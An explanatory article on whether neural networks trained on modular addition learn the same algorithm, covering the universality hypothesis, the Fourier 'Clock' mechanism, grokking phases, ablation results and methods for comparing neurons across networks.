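# Do neural networks converge on the same algorithm? The evidence from modular addition

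## What would it mean for two networks to learn the same algorithm?

Modular addition is the task of finding the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a clock, for example, four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock, because 14 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 12. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a neural network's weights and internal activity to try to explain how it computes its answers. Since 2023, they have trained many small networks on modular addition and analyzed how they work. These networks are small enough to explain almost completely, and training another takes little compute, so the task is a good place to test universality, the hypothesis that different networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. A feature here is a quantity inside the network that tracks some property of the input, and a circuit is a set of connected parts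 that carry out an identifiable computation.

Some studies report that networks learn a single algorithm for modular addition, and others report several. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the apparently different algorithms are versions of one general scheme. The disagreement is partly about what the networks do and partly about what should count as "the same" algorithm.

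### The universality hypothesis

In *Convergent Learning* (2015), an early attempt to test the idea, Li, Yosinski and colleagues trained four image classifiers with the same architecture on the same photographs, varying only the random initial weights. The four were almost equally accurate, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For every neuron in one network, the researchers then looked for the neuron in another whose responses to thousands of images correlated best with its own. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3, so some features recurred and others appeared in only one network. In an intermediate case, groups of neurons in two networks covered the same range of patterns although the individual neurons did not match, as might happen if one network used six neurons for the variation among faces and the other used five.

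The general claim comes from Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, an essay about reading algorithms off the weights of image classifiers: "Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks." They had found neurons that detect curves, and others that detect boundaries between coarse and fine patterns, in four architectures, but they called this evidence anecdotal. They also pointed out that correlated responses alone cannot show that two neurons detect the same feature, because a fur detector and a dog-body detector respond to much the same photographs.

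Olah and colleagues explained why universality matters by comparing it to cell biology. A general science of cells would have little point if every species had cells with entirely different organelles. If universality holds in its strongest form, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of features and look them up in each new model. If it mostly fails, they would have to pick a few models of particular social importance to study "and hope they stop changing every year".

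The consequence is more immediate for work on small networks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, reason that if the hypothesis holds, findings from small models will transfer to the large ones people use, and if it is false, the field should focus on automated methods that work directly on large models. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) raises a further concern. If small networks trained on the same task can learn unrelated circuits, a large language model might contain many unrelated circuits for a single task, and finding them all could become combinatorially difficult. This extrapolates from small networks to large ones, but it shows why a dispute about modular addition has attracted so much attention.

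Chughtai and colleagues split the hypothesis in two:

- **Strong universality:** the same specific features and circuits arise in all models that are trained in similar ways.
- **Weak universality:** there are common underlying principles, but any given network carries them out with features and circuits that are to some degree arbitrary.

Their experiments, on addition and on other ways of combining elements, favored the weak form over the strong one. Under strong universality, someone who has fully explained one network has also explained the next. Under weak universality, that person knows what kind of mechanism to expect but still has to examine the second network to find out which version it contains.

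### Four senses of "same"

*What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, criticizes the literature for mostly treating universality as one yes-or-no question, and divides it into separate questions with different answers. For modular addition, it is useful to ask separately whether two networks have the same outputs, features, circuit or abstract algorithm.

Two networks have the **same outputs** if they give the same answer to every input, but we can infer little from this about how they compute those answers. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time, to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. They then replaced the activity of chosen hidden units with the activity that a different input would have produced, and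 checked whether the output changed accordingly. The smallest set of units that controlled the answer more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. These counts depend on the chosen threshold, and in some networks the count changed during training while accuracy stayed the same. The experiment shows that equally accurate networks can have different circuits, but not whether a network with a two-unit circuit uses a different method from one with a four-unit circuit.

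Networks have the **same features** if they compute the same intermediate quantities, for instance if both contain a neuron that is active when a is even. They have the **same circuit** if corresponding features also connect to each other with corresponding weights. As Li and colleagues note, shuffling the neurons within a layer, along with their connections, gives an equivalent network, so neuron 17 in one network need not match neuron 17 in another.

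An **abstract algorithm** is a general procedure that different low-level computations can carry out. McCracken and colleagues illustrate it with breadth-first search, which explores a map of towns joined by roads by visiting the starting town, then every town one road away, then every town two roads away, and so on. In their example, one program uses a linked list and another a queue. Since a queue can be built out of a linked list, it helps to specify how each program stores its data. Suppose program A keeps the towns still to be visited in a row of numbered memory slots, with one counter for the next slot to read and another for the next slot to fill. Program B stores each town with the memory address of the next town in line, and has no counters. An instruction-by-instruction comparison of their machine code would show two different circuits. Yet both programs take towns off the list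 in order of arrival, so given the same map they visit the same towns in the same order. A depth-first search, which follows one road as far as it goes before turning back, ends with the same list of reachable towns but visits them in a different order, so its abstract algorithm is different.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, give an example that fits networks better. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. One method sorts the list and compares it with 1, 2, …, 10. Another looks for duplicates, since ten numbers drawn from ten possible values with no repeats must include them all. These are plainly different algorithms, but it is less clear whether sorting in ascending order and sorting in descending order are different too. Sun and Toneva treat variants of sorting as distinct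 algorithms within one broad family. They always judge sameness relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they find that a definition without one has pathological results.

At a coarse enough level of description, every accurate network does the same thing, "add the two numbers and take the remainder", so the claim that all networks share an algorithm is true but empty. The claim has content only if it describes steps that a working network could have failed to follow and that an experimenter can check inside the network. Even then, finding that a network fits one description does not rule out a rival description. Sun and Toneva cite earlier work in which the relation between algorithms and circuits is many-to-many, so that one circuit can fit several algorithmic descriptions.

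Strong universality requires networks to learn the same features and circuits, while weak universality requires only that they share an abstract algorithm. Most of the argument over modular addition is about whether networks that share an abstract algorithm also share features and circuits.

### The task and the networks

For n = 6 the complete task fits in a small table:

| a + b mod 6 | b = 0 | b = 1 | b = 2 | b = 3 | b = 4 | b = 5 |
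|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a = 0** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| **a = 1** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| **a = 2** | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| **a = 3** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **a = 4** | 4 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **a = 5** | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The n² pairs of inputs form the cells of a table. The experimenter picks some cells at random as the training set and keeps the rest as the test set. *Grokking* (Power, Burda and colleagues, 2022) compares this task to filling in the blanks of a Sudoku. The comparison fits because the network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, with no hint that 3 comes after 2. Power and colleagues note that, for a prime p, multiplying non-zero numbers modulo p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1 with the symbols renamed. Any orderly arrangement of the numbers inside a trained network must therefore come from the pattern of answers in the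 training cells.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used a standard configuration in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They set n = 113, which gives 12,769 pairs, and trained on 30% of them, roughly 3,830. The training and test sets together contain every possible pair, so a network that scores 100% on both gets every sum right.

The networks in these studies differ in detail but share a basic plan:

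1. Each input enters as a one-hot vector, a list of n entries with a 1 in the position of the number and 0 everywhere else. Some networks use this list directly. Others convert it first into a learned embedding, a row of adjustable numbers (often 128 of them) for each symbol.
2. In networks with attention, the input is a short sequence of three symbols: a, b and an equals sign. Attention moves information from the positions of a and b to the position of the equals sign, in proportions that may depend on the inputs.
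3. A hidden layer follows. Each of its neurons adds up its inputs with certain weights to get its preactivation, and then applies a nonlinear function. Usually this is the ReLU, which leaves positive values alone and turns negative ones into zero.
4. The output layer gives one score, or logit, for each candidate answer c from 0 to n − 1. The candidate with the highest logit is the network's prediction.

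A network without attention is a multilayer perceptron, and one with attention is a transformer. Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads (units that each move information independently) and 512 hidden neurons. McCracken and colleagues trained networks of both kinds, with one to four layers.

These networks often generalize to unseen examples only long after they have fitted their training examples, a pattern that Power and colleagues named grokking. In their most dramatic example, a network trained on half of the table for division modulo 97 had nearly perfect training accuracy within 1,000 steps, showed very little sign of generalizing until about 100,000, and needed close to a million to do as well on the unseen half. Less training data made the wait longer, and weight decay, which steadily pulls all weights toward zero during training, sharply reduced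 the amount of data a network needed to generalize. In the experiments of Nanda and colleagues, accuracy on unseen examples jumped after around 10,000 passes through the training set. For the question of universality, grokking is useful mainly as a marker, since a network that answers unseen sums correctly must contain something more general than a memorized list. Grokking alone is not enough to identify what the network has learned. It also occurs outside arithmetic and even outside neural networks. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, produced it on images, language and molecules and eliminated it on algorithmic tasks, and Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression.

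### Circles, waves and cosets

Power and colleagues plotted the output weights of a network trained on modular addition and found that the numbers lay in a ring. Most of the mathematics needed to explain such networks builds on this circular arrangement.

If the numbers 0 to n − 1 sit at equal distances around a circle, with a at the angle 2πa/n, then adding b means rotating by 2πb/n, and going past n − 1 leads back to 0. More generally, a can sit at the angle 2πfa/n, where the frequency f is a whole number. The sequence 0, 1, 2, …, n − 1 then winds around the circle f times. The point's horizontal coordinate is cos(2πfa/n) and its vertical coordinate is sin(2πfa/n). As a function of a, the cosine is a wave that repeats f times. A phase s shifts the wave to cos(2πf(a − s)/n), which has a peak at a = s. Frequencies f and n − f give the same cosine at whole numbers, so we only need to count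 frequencies up to n/2. For n = 113 there are 56 of them, leaving out the constant f = 0.

The discrete Fourier transform rewrites any list of n numbers as a sum of such waves. If x(a) is the entry for a, then

x(a) = m + Σ R(f) · cos(2πf(a − s(f))/n),

where m is the average of the list, the sum runs over the frequencies from 1 up to n/2, and each frequency has its own strength R(f) and phase s(f). The formula is exact. To find the strength of one frequency, multiply the list entry by entry with the cosine of that frequency and add up the products, then do the same with the sine. All other frequencies cancel out of both totals. If the totals are C and S, the strength is 2/n times √(C² + S²), or half of that in the special case f = n/2.

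Two lists for n = 6 show what the transform is good for. The list 3, 0, 0, 3, 0, 0 equals 1 + 2cos(2π·2a/6), which is a constant plus a single wave of frequency 2. The list 6, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, which picks out the number 0 alone, needs every frequency:

1 + 2cos(2πa/6) + 2cos(2π·2a/6) + cos(2π·3a/6).

A one-hot input contains every frequency at equal strength. So if the Fourier transform of a trained network's embeddings or neurons shows only a few strong frequencies, that simplicity came from training, not from the input.

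The remaining terms come from group theory. A group is a set with a rule for combining two elements, where the rule is associative, some element (the identity) changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. The numbers 0 to n − 1 under addition modulo n form the cyclic group Cₙ, with 0 as the identity and n − a as the inverse of a (0 is its own inverse). The 120 rearrangements of five objects also form a group, in which the order of combination matters. A network can learn the table of any finite group, just as it can learn the table for modular addition.

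A subgroup is a part of a group that is itself a group. In C₆, {0,3} is a subgroup because 3 + 3 = 0. Adding 1 to each of its elements gives {1,4}, and adding 2 gives {2,5}. Together with {0,3}, these sets are the subgroup's cosets, and the numbers in each coset leave the same remainder when divided by 3. Cosets allow a rough kind of addition, because the cosets of two numbers determine the coset of their sum. For example, any number in {1,4} plus any number in {2,5} is in {0,3}, so 4 + 5 must be 0 or 3. The even and odd numbers are the cosets of another subgroup, {0,2,4}. An even number plus an odd number is odd, so 4 + 5 is 3, the only odd number in {0,3}.

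Some waves have the same value at every member of a coset. For example, at frequency 2 modulo 6, the numbers 0 and 3 sit at the same point on the circle, as do 1 and 4, and 2 and 5, so a neuron that receives only this wave responds identically to both members of each coset. This happens whenever the frequency f and the modulus n have a common factor greater than 1. It never happens with a prime modulus such as 113, where the only subgroups are {0} and the whole group, and every frequency from 1 to 56 puts each number at a different point on the circle.

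## How does a trained network add numbers with sines and cosines?

In 2023, Nanda and colleagues gave the first detailed answer by working out how their one-layer transformer adds modulo 113. They found that it places the two inputs on circles, adds their angles, and scores each candidate answer by how close it lies to the summed angle. They called this Fourier multiplication. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) renamed it the Clock, because adding hours on a clock face works the same way. Later studies kept most of Nanda and colleagues' account of the computation's inputs and outputs but revised their description of the neurons in between.

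### Adding angles

For a given frequency f, write α = 2πfa/n, β = 2πfb/n and γ = 2πfc/n for the angles of a, b and a candidate answer c. The algorithm then has four steps:

1. The embedding turns a into cos α and sin α, and b into cos β and sin β, for a handful of frequencies.
2. The attention and hidden layers combine these into the cosine and sine of the summed angle, using the identities cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β and sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β.
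3. The output weights hold cos γ and sin γ for every candidate c. They combine with the result of step 2 to give cos(α + β − γ) = cos(α + β) cos γ + sin(α + β) sin γ.
4. The output layer adds up cos(α + β − γ) over all the frequencies in use, each with its own strength, and the total is the logit for c.

Step 2 is the difficult one for a neural network because it requires multiplying two quantities that both change with the input, which no weighted sum can do. Step 3 needs only a weighted sum, since the values of cos γ and sin γ are fixed weights.

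For example, if n = 7, a = 3 and b = 6, the ordinary sum is 9, so the correct answer is 2. At frequency 1, 3 is at about 154.3 degrees, with cosine −0.90 and sine 0.43, and 6 is at about 308.6 degrees, with cosine 0.62 and sine −0.78. The identities in step 2 give a cosine of about −0.22 and a sine of about 0.97, which are the coordinates of 2, at 102.9 degrees. The two angles add up to 462.9 degrees, which is one full turn plus 102.9. A full turn returns to the same point on the circle, so no separate step is needed to take the remainder. In step 3, the candidate c = 2 gets cos 0 = 1, the highest value a cosine can have, and every other candidate gets a lower value.

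Chughtai and colleagues describe the same steps with matrices. The cosine and sine of an angle are the entries of a matrix that rotates the plane by that angle, and multiplying two rotation matrices produces the sums of products in step 2.

### Why one frequency is not enough

In principle a single frequency gives the right answer, since only the correct c reaches 1 (as long as f and n have no common factor). The trouble is that some wrong answers come close. For the example above, these are the logits when every frequency has strength 1:

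| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | **2** | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | **1** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | 0.38 |
| Frequency 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | **1** | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Frequency 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | **1** | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 | 0.38 |
| 1 and 2 together | −1.12 | 0.40 | **2** | 0.40 | −1.12 | −0.28 | −0.28 | 1.60 |
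| All three | −0.50 | −0.50 | **3** | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.50 |

The margin is the gap between the logit of the correct answer and the highest logit of a wrong one. Frequency 1 puts the numbers around the circle in their usual order, so when the correct answer is 2, the wrong answers with the highest logits are 1 and 3. Frequency 2 puts them in a different order, with 5 and 6 next to 2. All the waves peak at the correct answer, but their other high points fall in different places, so adding them widens the margin.

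Modulo 113 the problem is much worse. Whichever of the 56 frequencies the network uses, two wrong answers lie 1/113 of a turn from the correct one. Their logits are cos(2π/113), or about 0.9985, which is only about 0.0015 below the correct answer's logit.

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency 14, answers that are wrong by 8 score almost as high as the correct answer, because 14 × 8 = 112, one less than the modulus, 113. At frequency 35, the same answers lie almost on the opposite side of the circle and score −0.99. Answers that are wrong by 16 score 0.99 and 0.96 at these two frequencies, but far below zero at frequency 52. If all five waves had equal strength, answers that are wrong by 16 would still have the highest total of any wrong answers, about 2.59. The correct answer would total 5, a margin of about 2.41.

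A network could also make up for a small margin by using larger weights. It exponentiates logits to turn them into probabilities, so a margin of 10 makes the correct answer about 22,000 times as probable as its closest rival. To reach that margin modulo 113, a network with one frequency would have to multiply its wave by roughly 6,500, while a network with the five frequencies above would have to multiply each wave by only about 4. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors using several frequencies. McCracken and colleagues did find networks that used a single frequency, but only rarely and at the extremes of the training settings they searched. They also argue that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n.

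### The waves inside the network

Nanda and colleagues trained their main network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training set, then looked for each step of the algorithm in the network's weights and activity.

They first applied a Fourier transform to the embedding across the 113 numbers and measured the total strength of each frequency. Only six of the 56 frequencies had more than negligible strength, and the later parts of the network made significant use of only five of those, the key frequencies listed above. This sparse pattern comes from training rather than from the one-hot inputs.

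At the output end of the network, each of the 512 hidden neurons has a weight for each of the 113 candidate answers. Step 3 predicts that these weights are built from ten waves, cos γ and sin γ at each key frequency. These waves reproduced the full set of weights with an error of less than 0.55% of its size.

The strength of each of the ten output waves is a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. If the network uses this algorithm, the sum for cos γ should vary with the inputs as cos(α + β), and the sum for sin γ as sin(α + β). For cos γ at frequency 14, the two largest terms were 44.6 cos α cos β and −43.6 sin α sin β. The identity requires coefficients of equal size and opposite sign, and these differ in size by about 2%. Across the ten sums, a single term in cos(α + β) or sin(α + β) accounted for between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance across inputs.

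A weighted sum of cos(α + β − γ) over the five key frequencies explained 95% of the variance in the logits. This is good evidence that the network uses few frequencies, but weak evidence about how it multiplies the waves. The Fourier transform can write any logits that depend only on how far c is from a + b as a sum of waves in a + b − c, even those of a lookup table that gives 1 to the correct answer and 0 to the rest. However, the lookup table would need all 56 frequencies at equal strength, while five were nearly enough for the trained network.

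The individual neurons give more direct evidence of the multiplication. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation (its value after the ReLU) with a second-degree combination of waves of a single frequency, which could include products such as cos α cos β as well as plain cosines and sines. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the fit explained more than 85% of the variance. The neurons also fell into separate groups by frequency. For instance, the 44 neurons that responded to frequency 14 had output weights with only that frequency. So the network runs something like five copies of the algorithm in parallel and adds their results.

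### What happens when parts are removed

A good fit can still miss what the network depends on, so Nanda and colleagues also performed ablations, in which they replaced or removed parts of the network and measured the effect on its loss. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct answer. The intact network had a loss of about 0.00000024, compared with about 4.73 for a network that assigns equal probability to all 113 answers.

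| Change to the network | Loss afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace the 433 neurons with their second-degree fits | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the cos(α + β) and sin(α + β) terms of the neurons' activity | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | 7.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Keep only the ten output directions that carry the key frequencies | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove those ten directions and keep everything else | 5.27 |

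The most telling result is in the last row, where removing the ten directions made the network do worse than random guessing, although most of its hidden activity remained. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the logits also raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did no harm.

In three of the rows, the loss fell when the researchers removed parts of the network. The loss was already tiny, so the improvement makes no practical difference, but it suggests that the removed parts were noise rather than a second method. The ablations show that the waves in α + β are necessary and nearly sufficient for the network's answers. They don't show how the network produces those waves, since any mechanism that delivered the same waves to the output layer would pass the same tests.

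### Three phases of training

The key frequencies also gave Nanda and colleagues a way to look behind the sudden improvement in grokking. They expected memorized answers to be spread over all frequencies, and the general method to be confined to the key ones. On that basis they defined two measures that they could track during training:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except a constant and the waves in α + β at the key frequencies. It is low when the angle-adding circuit works well by itself.
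- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low when the network can answer those examples without the angle-adding circuit.

Together the two measures divide training into three phases:

| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen sums | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | still high | begins to fall | rises |
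| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

In the first phase, the network fits its training examples without using the key frequencies of its final solution. In the second, the training loss stays low and the loss on unseen sums stays high, but the excluded loss rises, which shows that the network's answers to the training examples increasingly depend on the key frequencies. The angle-adding circuit is already in place by the time accuracy on unseen sums jumps. In the third phase, the network loses what remains of the memorized solution, which had been interfering with its answers to unseen sums.

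Nanda and colleagues attribute the second and third phases to weight decay. The sum of the squared weights fell smoothly during circuit formation and sharply during cleanup. When they trained without weight decay, the network never generalized and its excluded loss never rose, so the circuit apparently did not form. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, successfully replaced weight decay in some runs, so the network seems to need a suitable form of regularization, which doesn't have to be weight decay.

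Both measures require knowing the key frequencies, which the researchers read off the finished network. They also computed the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and took the highest value, which can be done without knowing the key frequencies, and the curves looked broadly similar. Neither version can predict when a network will start to generalize.

### Did other networks do the same?

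Most of these numbers come from a single network, but Nanda and colleagues repeated much of the analysis on 31 more. Four differed from the main network only in their random starting point. The other 27 varied in the amount of training data, the number of layers, the modulus (53 or 109 instead of 113) or the use of dropout. The researchers concluded that every network that was trained with weight decay and generalized used some variation of the algorithm.

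The five networks with identical set-ups are the most informative about universality:

| Network | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

No frequency occurs in more than two of the five networks, and each network uses three to five frequencies. In each of the four additional networks, deleting the key frequencies raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while deleting all the others lowered it. So networks that differed only in their random starting point fit the same general description but used different frequencies. Weak universality, as Chughtai and colleagues define it, predicts this result, while strong universality rules it out.

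The formula fit some of the 27 varied networks less well. In 23 of them, the predicted sum of cosines explained at least 84% of the variance in the logits. In three networks trained with light dropout, which used eight or nine frequencies each, it explained only 71% to 74%. The lowest figure, 63.9%, came from a network trained on 80% of the table. That network had only two key frequencies but still answered more than 99.95% of unseen sums correctly. Something other than the formula must account for the rest of the variance in its logits.

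All 32 networks were also transformers with learned embeddings, trained with a prime modulus. The study could not show whether networks without attention find the same solution, or whether a modulus with many factors leads to a different one.

### Where do the products come from?

The main gap in the 2023 account is in step 2. Nanda and colleagues showed that the middle of the network takes in waves in a and b and outputs waves in a + b, but they explained only part of how the network does the multiplication.

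The part they did explain takes place in the attention heads. A head reads a value v(a) from the first input and v(b) from the second, and mixes them in proportions p and 1 − p. Its output is

p · v(a) + (1 − p) · v(b) = ½(v(a) + v(b)) + (p − ½)(v(a) − v(b)).

If p were constant, this would be a plain weighted sum. But in the trained network, p − ½ was close to a wave in a minus the same wave in b. This formula explained 98% to 99% of the variance in each of the four heads. The last term therefore multiplies waves together. For example, if p − ½ and v(a) − v(b) are both proportional to cos α − cos β, their product contains cos α cos β and the squares of the two cosines.

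Only two of the four heads worked this way, one at frequency 35 and the other at frequency 52. The other two had opposite mixing proportions and nearly identical values, so their products canceled out and they only amplified the waves from the embedding. No head multiplied the waves at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, so those products must have arisen in the ReLU neurons. Nanda and colleagues did not explain how ReLU, which only replaces negative numbers with zero, could multiply waves.

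Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, called this layer the last black box in the modular addition networks and proposed an explanation. They studied transformers with constant attention, in which p is always ½ and the ReLU layer has to do all the multiplying. Suppose that a neuron's preactivation, its summed input before the ReLU, is cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) for some shift φ. By another standard identity, this equals

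2 cos((α − β)/2) · cos((α + β)/2 + φ).

The second factor is a wave in the summed angle, but at half the required rate. The ReLU can double the rate because ReLU(x) = (x + |x|)/2, and the absolute value of a cosine has two peaks for every peak of the cosine. The neuron's output therefore contains a wave in α + β + 2φ, along with unwanted parts that include a constant and a wave at the original half rate.

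The unwanted parts cancel out across neurons. If the shifts φ are spread evenly around the circle, and a neuron with shift φ has output weights proportional to cos(γ + 2φ), then adding up all the neurons leaves a multiple of cos(α + β − γ). With infinitely many neurons, the sum becomes an integral and the cancellation is exact, so Yip and colleagues describe the layer as approximating an integral with a finite number of rectangles. Their main network's weights closely matched the prediction. For one key frequency, the output shifts were almost exactly twice the input shifts, and a straight line through them explained over 99% of the variance. They report that the pattern held in 150 other transformers.

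Two later papers support this explanation in networks without attention. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same doubled shift in a ReLU network with 512 neurons trained modulo 23, with shifts spread almost uniformly within each frequency. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) covers a more general case, in which the waves in a and b have independent random shifts and the output weights use the sum of the two shifts. It proves that, for an odd prime modulus, the probability that such a layer gives the correct answer approaches 1 as the number of neurons grows.

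When the shifts for a and b are equal, the factor cos((α − β)/2) remains in the logits as an absolute value, so the margin depends on the difference between the inputs. This dependence is characteristic of the algorithm that Zhong and colleagues called the Pizza, which they contrasted with the Clock.

Nanda and colleagues modeled the neurons as second-degree waves, but they fitted the activations after the ReLU. McCracken and colleagues fitted the preactivations and found that most neurons in the first hidden layer are what they call simple neurons, whose preactivation is one cosine in a plus one cosine in b at the same frequency, with no products. The two fits are compatible, since passing a first-degree wave through a ReLU creates second-degree waves, but they place the multiplication in different parts of the network. If the preactivations contain almost no products, then the ReLU does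 most of the multiplication, and attention contributes little to it even in networks where attention is free to vary. *On the geometry and topology of representations* presents this as a correction to the 2023 account for the first layer only, because neurons in later layers can contain both first-degree and second-degree waves before the ReLU.

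## How do researchers compare the insides of trained networks?

Several choices affect what counts as evidence for universality, including whether to measure a neuron before or after the ReLU. Researchers can also examine single neurons, all the neurons that share a frequency, or the whole network, and two networks that match at one of these levels may differ at another.

### One neuron at a time

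Modular addition has so few inputs that a researcher can record how a neuron responds to every one. For n = 59 there are 3,481 input pairs (a, b), and the neuron's preactivations fill a table with a row for each a and a column for each b. *On the geometry and topology of representations* applies a two-dimensional Fourier transform to this table, which rewrites it as a sum of waves that each have one frequency along a and another along b. The strongest wave gives the neuron's frequency.

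The transform also shows whether the preactivation contains products of waves. If α and β are the angles of the inputs a and b, then cos α has frequency f along a and 0 along b, while cos β has frequency 0 along a and f along b. Their product, cos α cos β, equals ½cos(α + β) + ½cos(α − β), and each of these two waves varies along both a and b. So a neuron that receives products has strong frequencies that are nonzero along both inputs, which a neuron that only adds cos α and cos β lacks.

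The next step is to fit a formula. In the simple-neuron model of McCracken and colleagues, the preactivation is, up to an overall scale,

cos(2πf(a − s)/n) + cos(2πf(b − t)/n),

and the neuron's output weight for a candidate answer c is proportional to cos(2πf(c − s − t)/n). The phases s and t say which inputs the neuron prefers. It responds most strongly when a = s and b = t, and it then raises the logit of s + t more than any other. Trained neurons are often too noisy for a direct fit of the waves, so *On the geometry and topology of representations* estimates the phases from the input pair with the largest activation, or from the center of mass of all the activations.

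Researchers report how well a formula fits a table as R², the share of the variance in the table that the formula accounts for. An R² of 1 is a perfect fit, and an R² of 0 means the formula does no better than predicting the table's average for every entry. The simple-neuron model has only a frequency, two phases and a scale to adjust, so an R² close to 1 across 3,481 entries is very unlikely to occur by chance.

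Not every neuron has a single frequency. In narrow networks, some neurons have a weaker second frequency, which faded when McCracken and colleagues widened the hidden layer from 512 to 16,384 neurons. In about a quarter of their runs, they also found what they call fine-tuning neurons, which combine several related frequencies, such as 7, 14, 21, 28, 35 and 42 for addition modulo 91.

R² also doesn't measure how much the network depends on a neuron. In one network trained on addition modulo 91, McCracken and colleagues deleted a cluster of four fine-tuning neurons with little effect on accuracy. Deleting a neuron with a perfect fit could have just as little effect if its output weights were tiny.

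### Comparing neurons of different frequencies

Neurons of frequency 1 and 11 look very different on a graph because one wave rises and falls once and the other 11 times. To compare them, McCracken and colleagues use remapping, which reorders the numbers 0 to n − 1 for each neuron so that its wave has frequency 1.

The new order depends on a step size d. When f and n have no common factor, d is the number that makes f × d leave a remainder of 1 when divided by n. If n = 67 and f = 11, the step size is 61, because 11 × 61 = 671 = 10 × 67 + 1. Moving from a to a + 61 advances the wave by ten full turns plus 1/67 of a turn, which has the same effect as 1/67 of a turn. Counting in steps of 61 modulo 67 gives the order 0, 61, 55, 49, 43 and so on, in which the wave rises and falls only once.

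Remapping shows which numbers the neuron responds to similarly. If the wave peaks at 0 with a value of 1, it drops to about 0.51 at 1 and 66, the ordinary neighbors of 0, but is still about 0.996 at 6 and 61.

If f and n share a factor, researchers divide both by their greatest common factor before finding the step size. For n = 91 and f = 35, the greatest common factor is 7, which leaves 5 and 13. The step size is 8, because 5 × 8 = 40 = 3 × 13 + 1. The neuron takes only 13 distinct values, one for each coset of seven numbers, and remapping puts the 13 cosets in order.

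Remapping is a convenient way to draw graphs, and when n is prime it also preserves the task. Multiplying every number by d preserves sums, since d × a + d × b = d × (a + b), so the relabeled task is still modular addition. The network receives the numbers as unrelated symbols, so nothing in its input favors one labeling over another. In this sense, a neuron of frequency 11 is equivalent to a neuron of frequency 1.

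However, a single remapping applies to one frequency at a time, so it cannot remove every difference between networks that use several. Suppose one network modulo 113 uses frequencies 1 and 2, and another uses 1 and 3. In the first network, one frequency is double the other, and any relabeling preserves this (counting f and n − f as the same frequency). In the second, neither frequency is double the other, so no relabeling turns one network's set of frequencies into the other's, even though the individual neurons match after remapping.

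### All the neurons of one frequency

Studying neurons one at a time can hide how they work together. A simple neuron has the same form whatever its phases are, but how the phases are arranged across a frequency cluster determines what information the cluster carries.

To study a cluster of m neurons, *On the geometry and topology of representations* turns each neuron's table into a column of n² numbers and places the m columns side by side. Each row then represents one input pair as a point in m-dimensional space. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which these points vary most, and a few directions are usually enough to describe all the points.

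The simple-neuron model predicts how many. Suppose every neuron in the cluster has the same shift φ for both inputs. Then

cos(α + φ) + cos(β + φ) = (cos α + cos β) cos φ − (sin α + sin β) sin φ.

Only φ differs between neurons, so all of them are mixtures of the same two quantities, cos α + cos β and sin α + sin β. Two components describe the cluster completely, even if it has hundreds of neurons, and the points spread over a disc. If the shifts for a and b are independent, the neurons mix four quantities: cos α, sin α, cos β and sin β. The points then lie on a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one circle for a and another for b. The disc is a flattened torus, and flattening loses information. Whenever α and β are directly opposite each other on the circle, both sums are zero, so all such pairs land on the center of the disc.

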